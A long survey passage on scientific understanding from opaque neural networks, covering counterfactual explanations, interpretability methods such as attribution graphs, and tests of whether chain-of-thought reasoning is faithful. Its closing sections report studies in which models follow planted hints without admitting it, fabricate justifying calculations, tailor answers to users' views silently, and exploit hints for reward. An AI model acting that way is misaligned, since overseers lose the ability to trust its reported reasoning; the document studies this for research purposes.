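The three examples make a good case that links matter, but a weaker one that opacity doesn't. If three plants get the same light but different amounts of water, and grow to different heights, we can conclude that water matters, but not that light makes no difference.

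### Right for the wrong reasons

The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart think that scientists need to know more about their networks than Sullivan allows. They accept that it doesn't matter how a program multiplies the numbers from 1 to 7, but only because we know exactly what the answer should be. The case is different for a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels. There are about 10²³⁶ such images, and nobody has a rule for deciding which digit, if any, each one shows. We have only some tens of thousands of examples that people have labelled. So we can't ignore how the network works on the grounds that it computes the right function, because we don't know what that function is.

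It is also hard to explain why networks do so well on new examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels on standard image sets, so that a picture of a dog might carry the label "truck", and trained networks on the result. The networks still learned to reproduce the shuffled labels, which they could only have done by memorising them. With the correct labels, networks of the same kind find patterns that hold for new images. Theorists have only partly explained why. Räz and Beisbart conclude that a network's success might rest on features that have little to do with why its predictions are true.

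Räz and Beisbart, like Sullivan, discuss a network that estimated how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. It was very accurate, but it classed patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often, because hospitals already had treatment plans for them. Sullivan thinks the network found a real link, but not the one doctors needed to plan treatment. Räz and Beisbart think it was often right for the wrong reasons.

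The network may even have been right about one what-if question. If a patient had not had asthma, she would not have received the special treatment, and her risk might well have been higher. But a doctor wants to know what would happen if the hospital sent her home, and relying on the network for that could kill her. To notice the danger, somebody has to know a fact about the model, that it counts asthma as lowering the risk, and a fact about the world, that hospitals treat asthma patients differently. This seems to support Räz and Beisbart, who say that we can't neatly separate reducing link uncertainty from understanding the model.

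They also doubt that Deep Patient gives even a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records, but it doesn't describe a possible cause. Still, they allow that a scientist can understand a subject somewhat better if she learns from a network which things are correlated. She could then say which patients are likely to become ill, though perhaps not what would have kept any of them well.

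### Five conditions

In 2025, Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, tried to say exactly what it would take for a scientist to understand why something is so from a network's prediction. He imagines that she has trained the network and run it successfully, but knows nothing special about how it works. Drawing on several accounts of understanding, including Hills's, he arrives at five conditions:

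1. There is an explanation, meaning an argument for the prediction that also does something more, such as citing a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leaves out whatever is irrelevant.
2. The explanation is true, or at least fits the central facts.
3. She accepts it.
4. She can reason with it.
5. She has good grounds for accepting it.

Beisbart's main example is weather forecasting. In 2021 Jonathan Weyn and colleagues trained a set of 32 networks on past weather, with almost no meteorology built in, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have beaten the conventional models. If one of Weyn's networks predicts a storm, we can turn its prediction into an argument: temperature and pressure have certain values today, tomorrow's weather depends on them in the way the network calculates, and so there will be a storm. With the second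 premise, we just assume that the network is right. In a conventional simulation, the equations for air flow would take the place of that premise. The network's weights may amount to something similar, but the scientist can't tell.

She could still have good reason to believe that the network contains the correct explanation, whatever it is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is when you don't, so you can get there by following her but can't give anyone directions.

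The scientist can also answer what-if questions by running the network again with, say, lower pressure over the coast. Beisbart replies that the scientist and the computer then have the ability together, as with the gardener and his table. Or she might run the network so often that she learns to anticipate its forecasts. Beisbart thinks she would then understand the weather better as a subject, but not why this storm is coming, because she has no explanation to reason from.

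Grimm might be more generous to her, since she can answer a range of what-if questions without help. But it is unclear whether she answers them correctly. When she lowers the pressure and changes nothing else, she learns what the network would output. The real atmosphere might never be in that state, and the records the network learned from may contain nothing like it.

According to Beisbart, low link uncertainty would not solve this problem. We might have excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains anything that counts as an explanation.

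Beisbart is more optimistic about scientists who use many runs of a model as part of a larger investigation. Benedikt Knüsel and Christoph Baumberger trained a model on climate data and ran it with and without human influence. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This answers the important what-if question of how warm the earth would be without us. But the method works only if no other cause of warming changes along with the one the scientists vary, and to be sure of that, they must already know a good deal about the climate. Beisbart uses the phrase "explanation in, explanation out" for another case, in which researchers recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on the orbits of the planets, but had built Newton's other laws into it.

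### Regularities and skills

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) thinks that Sullivan expects too much explanation from these networks and has misidentified what is missing. Jensen treats them as *phenomenological models*, which describe a regularity in what we observe without saying what produces it. A harbour master who fits a formula to years of recorded tides has such a model, and it could predict high water very well even if he did not know that the moon affects the tides. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) make a similar comparison and argue that people can build machine learning models with little regard for the theory of the subject.

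On this view, networks are quite unlike Schelling's checkerboard, which supplied a mechanism but needed evidence that it operates in real cities. The makers of the retina network lacked a mechanism, though they had plenty of evidence that retinas differ between men and women. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. A scientist in this position can say what to expect if she *observes* a different retina, but not what would happen if somebody changed something, such as a patient's hormones.

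Sullivan could reply that not knowing the mechanism is one kind of link uncertainty, since she wants evidence that a network has found real causes and not just signs of them. But Jensen's distinction is still useful for deciding what to do next. Sullivan's suggested studies for Deep Patient include more statistical models and a clinical trial. More models would mainly confirm that the patterns are real, while a trial could show what makes a difference to the disease, which is closer to what Jensen thinks we lack.

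Michael Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, argues that other things besides explanation are worth wanting. On his account, a person has *pragmatic understanding* of something if she has the skills to work with it successfully and reliably for her own ends, and deserves credit for acquiring them. The ability to spot a tumour in an X-ray counts because it takes training, but good eyesight doesn't, because most people do nothing to earn it.

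One of Stuart's examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. He thinks AlphaFold has no pragmatic understanding, since it can't be responsible for its abilities. But he says any laboratory that uses it has some pragmatic understanding of how proteins fold, spread across the scientists and their instruments. A biologist who has learned to use it well might answer practical what-if questions, such as which of several candidate proteins would have the shape she needs, without having any idea why it would have that shape.

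Stuart says that she first gains skill with the tool, and gains skill with proteins only through it. This seems a real gain, and the tool's opacity need not prevent it. He adds that grasping an explanation is probably a skill too, so understanding why something is so requires some pragmatic understanding. But the skill of getting good predictions from AlphaFold may not be the skill she needs to follow an explanation of protein folding.

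### When the system writes out its reasons

Most of this debate is about networks that return only a prediction, but many systems now answer in sentences. A scientist can ask one why it expects a storm, and it might write that a cold front is pushing under warm, moist air. She then has an explanation she can assess and reason with, which Beisbart's scientist lacked. She can work out for herself that drier air would have made the storm less likely. It matters less to her whether there is also an explanation hidden in the weights.

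But she may not have learned why the system predicted the storm. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the system's output. The system might have made its forecast by comparing today's weather map with similar maps from the past, and then written a textbook account of cold fronts that happens to be correct. That account would explain the storm but not the forecast. Conversely, a system could faithfully report that it rated a pneumonia patient as low risk because of her asthma, but a reader who concluded that asthma protects people from pneumonia would be badly wrong.

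So the written reasons need evidence linking them to the world, just as the prediction did. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) argues that when scientists have only observational data, many incompatible mechanisms can fit the data almost equally well. Neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is then enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism. For example, a system that had seen only unpruned fruit trees could write a convincing account of either of the two theories about them, and someone would still need to prune a tree to find out which was right.

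Beisbart suggests one way to do without such tests. If a network predicted correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to believe that it was not tracking real laws or causes. He thought the networks at the time were too narrow for this argument. The argument may be more persuasive for the general-purpose systems of 2026, although a system can be good at many subjects and still have the wrong account of one of them.

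Sullivan leaves open what would take the place of empirical evidence in mathematics. A computer can check that every step of a proof follows from the ones before, which settles whether the theorem is true. But that check does not cover any paragraph the system adds in English about *why* the theorem is true.

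## What interpretability tools say would have happened otherwise

The European court suggested that a company could explain a refusal by telling the customer how different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists already had methods for working this out. These methods are among the *interpretability tools*, which people use to examine an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal workings and find out why it produced an output. Most of these tools can be used to answer what-if questions, so we can ask which questions each one covers and how often the answers are right.

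### One way to get the loan

Suppose a lender's system scores applicants with this formula:

score = income + 2 × years in current job

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the system approves anyone who scores at least 60. Nadia earns 40 and has been in her job for 5 years, so she scores 50 and the system refuses her. The lender keeps the formula secret but tells her that she would have passed with an income of 50.

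This is a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a small change to the input that would have flipped the output. It is true, because 50 + 10 is 60. But Nadia can't tell from it what would happen if she earned 45 after 7 years in the job. (She would score 59, and the system would refuse her again.) She also can't tell that moving to a new job that pays 50 wouldn't help, because her years would drop to zero and her score would still be 50. Anyone who had the formula could work out both answers in a few seconds.

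Sandra Wachter and colleagues, who proposed explanations of this kind, report the nearest change. To measure distance, they divide the change in each input by how much people typically differ on that input, and add up the results. Suppose applicants typically differ from the median by 10 in income and by 2 in years. Raising Nadia's income by 10 then counts as a distance of 1, and adding 5 years as 2.5, so the lender tells her about income. If applicants typically differed by 10 years instead, the 5 years would count as only 0.5, and the lender would tell her that she needed 10 years in her job. The same formula would give Nadia a different explanation because the other applicants were different.

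Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, asks whether counterfactual explanations identify causes in Woodward's sense. Nadia's income is a cause in this sense, since changing it alone would have changed the output. When the nearest change involves several inputs, Baron treats them as a single variable and calls each one part of a cause. So he thinks these explanations always give causal information. But they may not give all of it, because the search looks only for the nearest changes. For example, Nadia's time in her job was also a cause of the refusal, but the lender did not mention it.

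Sometimes the omission is serious. Baron imagines an applicant, Alex, who suspects that a bank's system turned him down because of his race. A dishonest bank could measure distance so that a change of race always counted as further away than a change of income, savings or debt. The bank's explanations would then never mention race, although they would all be true. An honest bank might also leave race out if it reported only changes that applicants could make. Another of Baron's applicants, Sara, learns that she would have got her loan if she had been six years younger. She can't change her age, but the explanation may give her grounds to challenge the decision.

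Baron's remedy is to give people two lists. The first contains practical changes they could make. The second contains every input that caused the output, alone or in combination, with a guarantee that nothing is missing. Compiling the second list could take a great deal of computing, because a system with 20 inputs has more than a million possible groups of inputs, and the search may have to try many values for each group. Baron leaves open whether this is feasible.

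A complete list of causes would help Alex, who mainly wants to know whether his race mattered. It would help Nadia less. She would learn that her income and her years in the job were the only causes of the refusal, but she would also need to know how the two combine to work out what would happen with an income of 45 and 7 years in the job.

### Giving the rule as well

Buijsman (2022) argues in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* that a counterfactual explains very little without a rule. Like Woodward, he wants an explanation to include a generalization that also covers at least one case with a different outcome. Suppose a baseball breaks a window, and someone tells you that a slower ball would not have broken it. Buijsman says this seems to explain the breakage only because it suggests a rule, that glass breaks when something hits it fast enough. The window would also have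 survived if the earth had been much heavier, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but most people would find that baffling until someone told them the rule behind it.

When people supply the rule themselves, they may get it wrong. Nadia might conclude that everyone who earns 50 gets a loan. AI systems can also follow rules that nobody would think of. One image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. "If the shovel had been red, the system would not have labelled the picture 'banana'" is a valid counterfactual explanation by Wachter's definition, but it makes sense only once we suspect that the classifier labels mostly yellow pictures "banana".

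So Buijsman advises designers to state a rule together with a contrasting case. Nadia's lender could simply give her the formula. Some existing tools come close to following this advice. In an example from one tool, LORE, the system refuses a clerk under 26 with no car and an income of 800, and would have approved an income above 900. But LORE gives no rule for incomes between 800 and 900, so the clerk doesn't know what would happen at 850.

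A rule can also be accurate and still explain badly. A list of every possible input and its output would never be wrong, but it would explain no better than the gardener's giant table. Buijsman prefers rules that are abstract and apply to more than one system. An abstract rule might mention "mostly yellow" instead of the colours of particular pixels. One classifier learned to recognise the tench, a fish, by looking for fingers, because most of its training photographs showed somebody holding the fish. The general rule is that systems tend to use whatever nearly always accompanies their target in the training data. The same rule could explain why a hiring system for engineers rejects women. It also answers a what-if question about training, since it implies that the classifier would have been more reliable with more photographs of tench without fingers.

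Woodward's theory is about causes, one might object, while the lender's formula is mathematics. Buijsman accepts this in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. He now thinks that the causes are in the computer that runs the program, and that an explanation of the program describes a non-causal kind of dependence. But he keeps the what-if standard. It is hard to say what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, whereas anyone with access to the lender's system can enter an income of 50 and see what it does.

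### Useful approximations

Unlike the lender's formula, a large neural network is too big to write out in a few lines, so many tools build a simpler model that imitates it. LIME, one of the best known, fits a linear formula much like the lender's to the network's behaviour on inputs close to the one being explained.

Suppose the lender's real system is more complicated than its formula and ignores any years in a job after the eighth. The formula is exactly right for people in situations close to Nadia's. But it predicts that she would pass after 10 years in her job on her present income, when she would actually score 56.

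*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher 2022) discusses the objection that all tools of this kind produce rationalizations rather than real explanations. The simple model computes its answers in a completely different way from the network and sometimes gets different answers, so critics doubt that it can be used to explain why the network did what it did.

Fleisher replies that the same is true of *idealizations*, scientific models that deliberately misrepresent things, such as one that treats a basketball as a point. Philosophers of science widely agree that we can learn a lot from such models. If LIME's formula is an idealized model of a network, it doesn't have to match the network perfectly or work in the same way.

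This seems right about how the model works. If Nadia wants to know what the system would do with other inputs, it doesn't matter how her formula arrives at its answers, so long as they are correct for the inputs she is likely to try. Somebody who models the basketball as a point presumably knows not to use the model for questions about spin. But Nadia doesn't know that her formula fails after the eighth year, and staying in her job is one of the few things she can do to raise her score. Fleisher's defence therefore works best for tools that indicate where their approximations fail.

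Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, accept that LIME and counterfactual explanations are useful in particular cases, but argue that they cannot be used to predict how a system will behave in new situations. Their example is CLIP, an AI system that learned to match images with text from the internet. Researchers made CLIP classify an apple as a phone by sticking a label that said "phone" on the apple. Ordinary testing would not have predicted this. A tool that highlights the important parts of an image could highlight the label, but it would not explain why CLIP relies on the label instead of the apple.

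Researchers studying CLIP's internals found neurons that respond to both images and written text. Knowing about these neurons makes it easy to predict that other labels will fool CLIP too. Kästner and Crook point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in an airport weapons scanner.

People can find out how CLIP responds to a labelled apple by trying it, without looking inside the network, but they are much more likely to think of trying it if they know about the neurons. Kästner and Crook recommend *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies how the parts of a trained network work together to produce its behaviour. They think researchers should approach a complex network as biologists approach an organism, by working out what its parts do and interfering with them to see what changes. They accept that this may take much more time and labour than applying a tool like LIME.

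### Changing a network from the inside

When a network processes an input, each of its units computes a number, called its *activation*, and passes it on to other units. Researchers can overwrite these numbers while the network is running. One common way of doing this is *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on one input and note the output.
2. Run it on another input and record the activations.
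3. Run it on the original input again, but replace some of the activations with the recorded ones.
4. Let the network finish as usual, and see whether the output has changed.

Suppose the lender's system is a small network, and we suspect that one of its units holds the points for years in a job. For Nadia, this unit is at 10. Omar earns 30 and has been in his job for 12 years, so for him the unit is at 24. He scores 54, and the system refuses him too. If we now run the network on Nadia's application but replace her 10 with Omar's 24, she should score 64 and get the loan. If she does, we have good evidence that the unit holds the points for years in a job. The approval can't have been copied over from Omar, because the network refused him as well.

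*Causal abstraction* extends this method to a hypothesis about how a whole network works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. Researchers write the hypothesis as a simple algorithm, such as "double the years, add the income, and compare the total with 60", and match each step to some part of the network. Then they make the same replacements in the algorithm and the network and measure how often the two give the same output, which is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. If it is 100 percent, the algorithm correctly predicted the network's output after every replacement the researchers tried.

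This is close to what Woodward asks of an explanation, except that the researchers intervene on parts of the network rather than on its input. They still have to come up with the algorithm, which is easy for a loan formula but much harder for a system that can write poetry.

### From Dallas to Austin

In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method that does not require them to guess the algorithm beforehand. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic had released the year before. The method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the steps by which a model gets from a particular prompt to the next word of its answer. (Strictly, it is the next *token*, which may be only part of a word.)

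A single unit in a language model often does several unrelated jobs, so a diagram of the units would be hard to read. Researchers therefore train a second model to imitate parts of the original. The second model has its own units, called *features*, and only a few are active at any time. Many features respond to something people can recognise, such as mentions of Texas. The second model for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

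To make a graph for a prompt, they first add corrections to the second model so that it exactly reproduces the original's calculations on that prompt. They also hold fixed the model's *attention*, the process that moves information from one word to another. Then they calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection between them. Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5. It then contributes 2 to "say Austin". Finally, they remove everything that has little effect on the output and group similar features under one label.

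In one case, researchers gave Claude the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Claude might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have worked it out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as a person probably would. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to produce "Austin".

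The graph describes the second model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, but the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude no longer answered with a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

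Changing the prompt could not have shown this. If we replace "Dallas" with "Oakland", Claude will say "Sacramento" whether it works out the state first or has memorised a capital for every city. We can tell these two possibilities apart only by changing the state and leaving the city alone. So the experiment lets us answer a what-if question about Claude that no counterfactual explanation of Nadia's kind could.

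Claude used a direct route as well as the two-step one. The graph had connections that ran straight from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that Claude had partly memorised the answer. Some of the agreement between the graph and the experiments is weak evidence for the graph, because the researchers' way of changing features holds part of the model fixed, which guarantees that certain features will respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on how the changes affect Claude's answers.

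### How often the graphs work

Lindsey and colleagues chose their published cases, including the Dallas case, from the ones that worked. They say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of what was going on in the model.

One problem is that the second model does not imitate the original very well. Ameisen and colleagues tested such an imitation of a smaller language model with 18 layers. Without corrections for individual prompts, the imitation chose the same next word as the original only half the time, on a test that left out the easiest words. The graphs also do not explain attention. They can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

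The graphs are also very large. The researchers can usually remove nine tenths of the features and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, but what remains often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can sometimes find the key mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in an hour or two, but needs more time for the experiments.

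That is fast for one word, but a system may take millions of words to reach a superhuman conclusion. Suppose the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis had 17 million lines, and researchers wanted just one graph for each line. At an hour per graph, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 8,500 years.

AI systems can do some of this work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort features into groups, which people had previously done by hand. Its groups were as easy to interpret as the ones people made. It found a group for the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas. They also had it label 1,000 graphs of how a model continued passages from Wikipedia, and used a language model to pick out the ones a person should look at. This saves a lot of labour, but finding a group labelled "Texas" does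 not prove that the answer depended on it, so a person or program still has to intervene on the group to check.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have reproduced and extended the work on attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies the method to FLUX.1, an image-generation model, and warns that a graph can be internally consistent and still wrongly predict what happens in the original model. To check for this, the paper compares the graph's predictions with the effects of switching off single features in FLUX.1. They matched about as well as in earlier work on a language model, though the two tests were not identical. The 86 outputs the paper explains were chosen as case studies, so they may not be typical.

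Other recent work makes predictions about interventions the main measure of success. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method that learns to rank the parts of a language model by their importance to an answer. To score a ranking, researchers interfere with every part below a certain rank and measure how much of the model's original preference between answers remains. They leave only the top 0.1 percent intact at first, then gradually more. If the ranking is good, most of the preference remains even when very few parts are intact. The tests cover 12 combinations of task and model, but the largest model is Llama-3.1-8B, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

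*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness along the same lines. An account of which parts matter is faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of interventions to within a stated margin of error, and if training prepared the model for the altered states. The second condition addresses a weakness of the experiments. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with places that were not US states, they sometimes had to make the new features unusually strong before Claude's answer changed. We may learn little about how a model normally works by pushing it into a state that it never reaches in normal use.

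### Too many explanations

Even if an explanation of a network passes every test, other explanations may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

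There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual interpretability strategies to find out how the network did it.

They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that could do the whole job on their own. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons in each circuit as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which makes more than 45,000 explanations. Then they started from two possible algorithms and used interchange interventions, as in causal abstraction, to look for places where the network might be carrying them out. They found 159 places with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

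When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit method found rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one explanation. Training a network to do several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

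These networks are much smaller and simpler than Claude, and a large model trained on a huge variety of text might allow fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models needs to show why.

Their circuit test is also limited to whether a circuit would still give the right answers without the rest of the network. It doesn't show what would happen if only the circuit were removed. With 85 circuits that can each do the job, another might well take over. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also require researchers to justify leaving out the other parts of the network. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

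Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem with causal abstraction. A network may spread one piece of information over many units, so researchers often use a mathematical function, called an *alignment map*, to translate the activations into the variables of their algorithm. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can do little more than add the activations together in different proportions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if we allow maps of any complexity, every network matches every algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions.

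Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. In one task, a language model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They looked for an algorithm that solves this task in untrained language models with random weights. With complex enough maps, they got an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. The models could not do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the maps.

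Insisting on linear maps avoids this result, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and growing evidence suggests that they do not always. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They also found that as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This suggests that trained models contain some structure of the right kind, though a perfect score alone cannot prove it.

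The Dallas experiment is less open to this objection. The researchers chose and labelled their groups of features before measuring the effects of changing them, and they took the California features from a different prompt. They did not search for whatever change would make Claude say "Sacramento". But a quite different grouping of the features might still have passed the same tests.

Whether that matters depends on what people want the explanation for. Méloux and colleagues note that some philosophers would be content with any explanation that lets us predict and control a system, even if it has rivals. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics seem to describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Someone who only wants to predict what a network will do with a new input could choose between explanations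 in the same way. But this wouldn't be enough for an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability from the network, because she might disable one circuit and leave another that does the same thing.

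## AI systems' explanations of their own reasoning

A trained person may need an hour or two to understand the attribution graph for a single word. Asking the system itself is much quicker. Most AI systems will say in plain English why they gave an answer, and such a *self-explanation* can cover a whole argument at once. Many researchers rely on such text. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7 percent depended on a model's written reasoning being a true account of how it reached its answers.

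### Reasons written before and after the answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the question and on everything written so far. *Chain of thought* is text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, a model might write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13, and then that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. People first got models to do this by asking them to think step by step. Developers now also train models to do it, often by rewarding correct final answers.

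The written steps usually help. Once the model has written "13", it can use that number in the next step, much as a person uses notes on scrap paper. But each token also comes from a long calculation inside the network that the text does not show. Rewarding the model for the right answer does nothing to make the written steps an accurate record of that calculation. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that writes the third side as 16, then adds 13 without comment and gets 30. Anyone who followed the written steps would get 33, so the model must have got the 13 some other way.

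A model can also explain an answer it has already given. It has learned to do this from text in which people explain human decisions, so its explanation may simply be what a person would say. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. But Lindsey and colleagues had traced the calculation and found that some of the model's features added "something near 36" to "something near 60", while others worked out the last digit.

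For Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation only has to identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they are related. It can leave out the rest. They compare such an explanation to the idealized models that Fleisher defends. It is hard to tell whether an explanation meets this standard, and researchers mostly use two tests.

### Planting a hint

The best-known version of the *hint test* comes from a 2025 Anthropic paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, some at graduate level, with and without a hint. If a model answered C without a hint but switched to A when given a hint that the answer was A, the hint probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint and relied on it. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so the researchers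 also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

They used six kinds of hint. In one, the user said she thought the answer was A. In another, the conversation showed the model already giving that answer. The others were a black square marking the hinted option, a label containing the answer, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

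When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. When further training led models to exploit the hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

A model that leaves the hint out of its explanation can also invent reasoning to replace it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which the prompt for a trigonometry problem suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation in which it multiplied a cosine of 0.8 by 5 to get 4. An examination of the model's internals showed that it had worked backwards, choosing 0.8 because it would lead to 4.

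Later results vary widely. Young ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, and they mentioned the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. On average, they mentioned 79.4 percent of the hints about unauthorised access but only 35.5 percent of the hints about their own earlier answers. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, nearly twice its score in the Anthropic paper, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The average also depended on the scoring method. It was 69.7 percent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning and 82.6 percent with a method that looked for keywords first. So these percentages are probably more useful for comparing models within one experiment than for measuring how faithful any model is.

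*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases where a hint changed a model's answer. In 55.4 percent of them, only the reasoning before the answer mentioned the hint, and in another 11.8 percent, neither the reasoning nor the answer did. Someone who reads only the final answer would therefore miss the hint in most of these cases. Many companies now show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out more.

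Anthropic has reported that its newer models no longer follow such hints often enough for the test to work. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* disputes this. An automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every model still followed some wrong hints, and the GPT-5.6 models followed them fairly often but rarely mentioned them. All 30 models were more likely to mention a hint when it was wrong than when it was right. The typical gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after the researchers left out questions that a model could sometimes answer correctly without the hint.

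Hints can also reach a model in less obvious ways. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's political or moral views, either as a plain summary or as emails or notes from which they had to infer the views. This information came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a program that fetches emails. When their answers matched the user's views, all 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer if the information came from a tool rather than the user's message, or if they had to infer the views rather than read a summary. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them write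 this more often.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test treats an omission as an error. A hint might lead a model to notice a good argument for A, and that argument might then produce the answer. They found that a hint can change an answer through the chain of thought even if the text never mentions the hint. Models also mentioned hints more often when allowed more computation, up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. But a lack of space can't be the whole problem, since the less faithful chains in the Anthropic paper were the longer ones.

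Their objection is a good reason not to call every such explanation false. But someone who reads an incomplete explanation still can't tell that the model would have answered C without the hint. The test also covers only the hint that researchers planted, so a model could mention it every time and still be wrong about everything else that affected its answer.

### Predicting the next answer

The other test is closer to Woodward's what-if questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging an explanation by its *counterfactual simulatability*, meaning whether people can use it to predict the model's answers to altered questions.

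Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer yes when asked whether sparrows, penguins and ostriches can fly. If it answers yes only for sparrows, one of the reader's three predictions is correct, and the explanation has a *precision* of 33 percent. A question about bats would not count, because the explanation implies nothing about them.

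Chen and colleagues also score *generality*, which is higher when an explanation helps with more varied questions. They rate the similarity of each pair of altered questions from 0 to 1, then subtract the average from 1. If the three pairs in the bird example scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average would be 0.6 and the generality 0.4.

On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 percent when it wrote them before the answer and 84 percent when it wrote them afterwards. In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca, because most Moroccans are Muslim and pork is not common there. A reader would expect it to say pork belly was hard to find too, but it said the opposite. People's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision. So training a model to write explanations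 that people like may not help them predict what it will do.

A precision of 80 percent may sound better than it is, because a reader might have guessed many of the answers without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore measure how much an explanation adds:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

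If readers predict 70 percent of answers correctly without the explanation and 79 percent with it, they improve by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30 percent.

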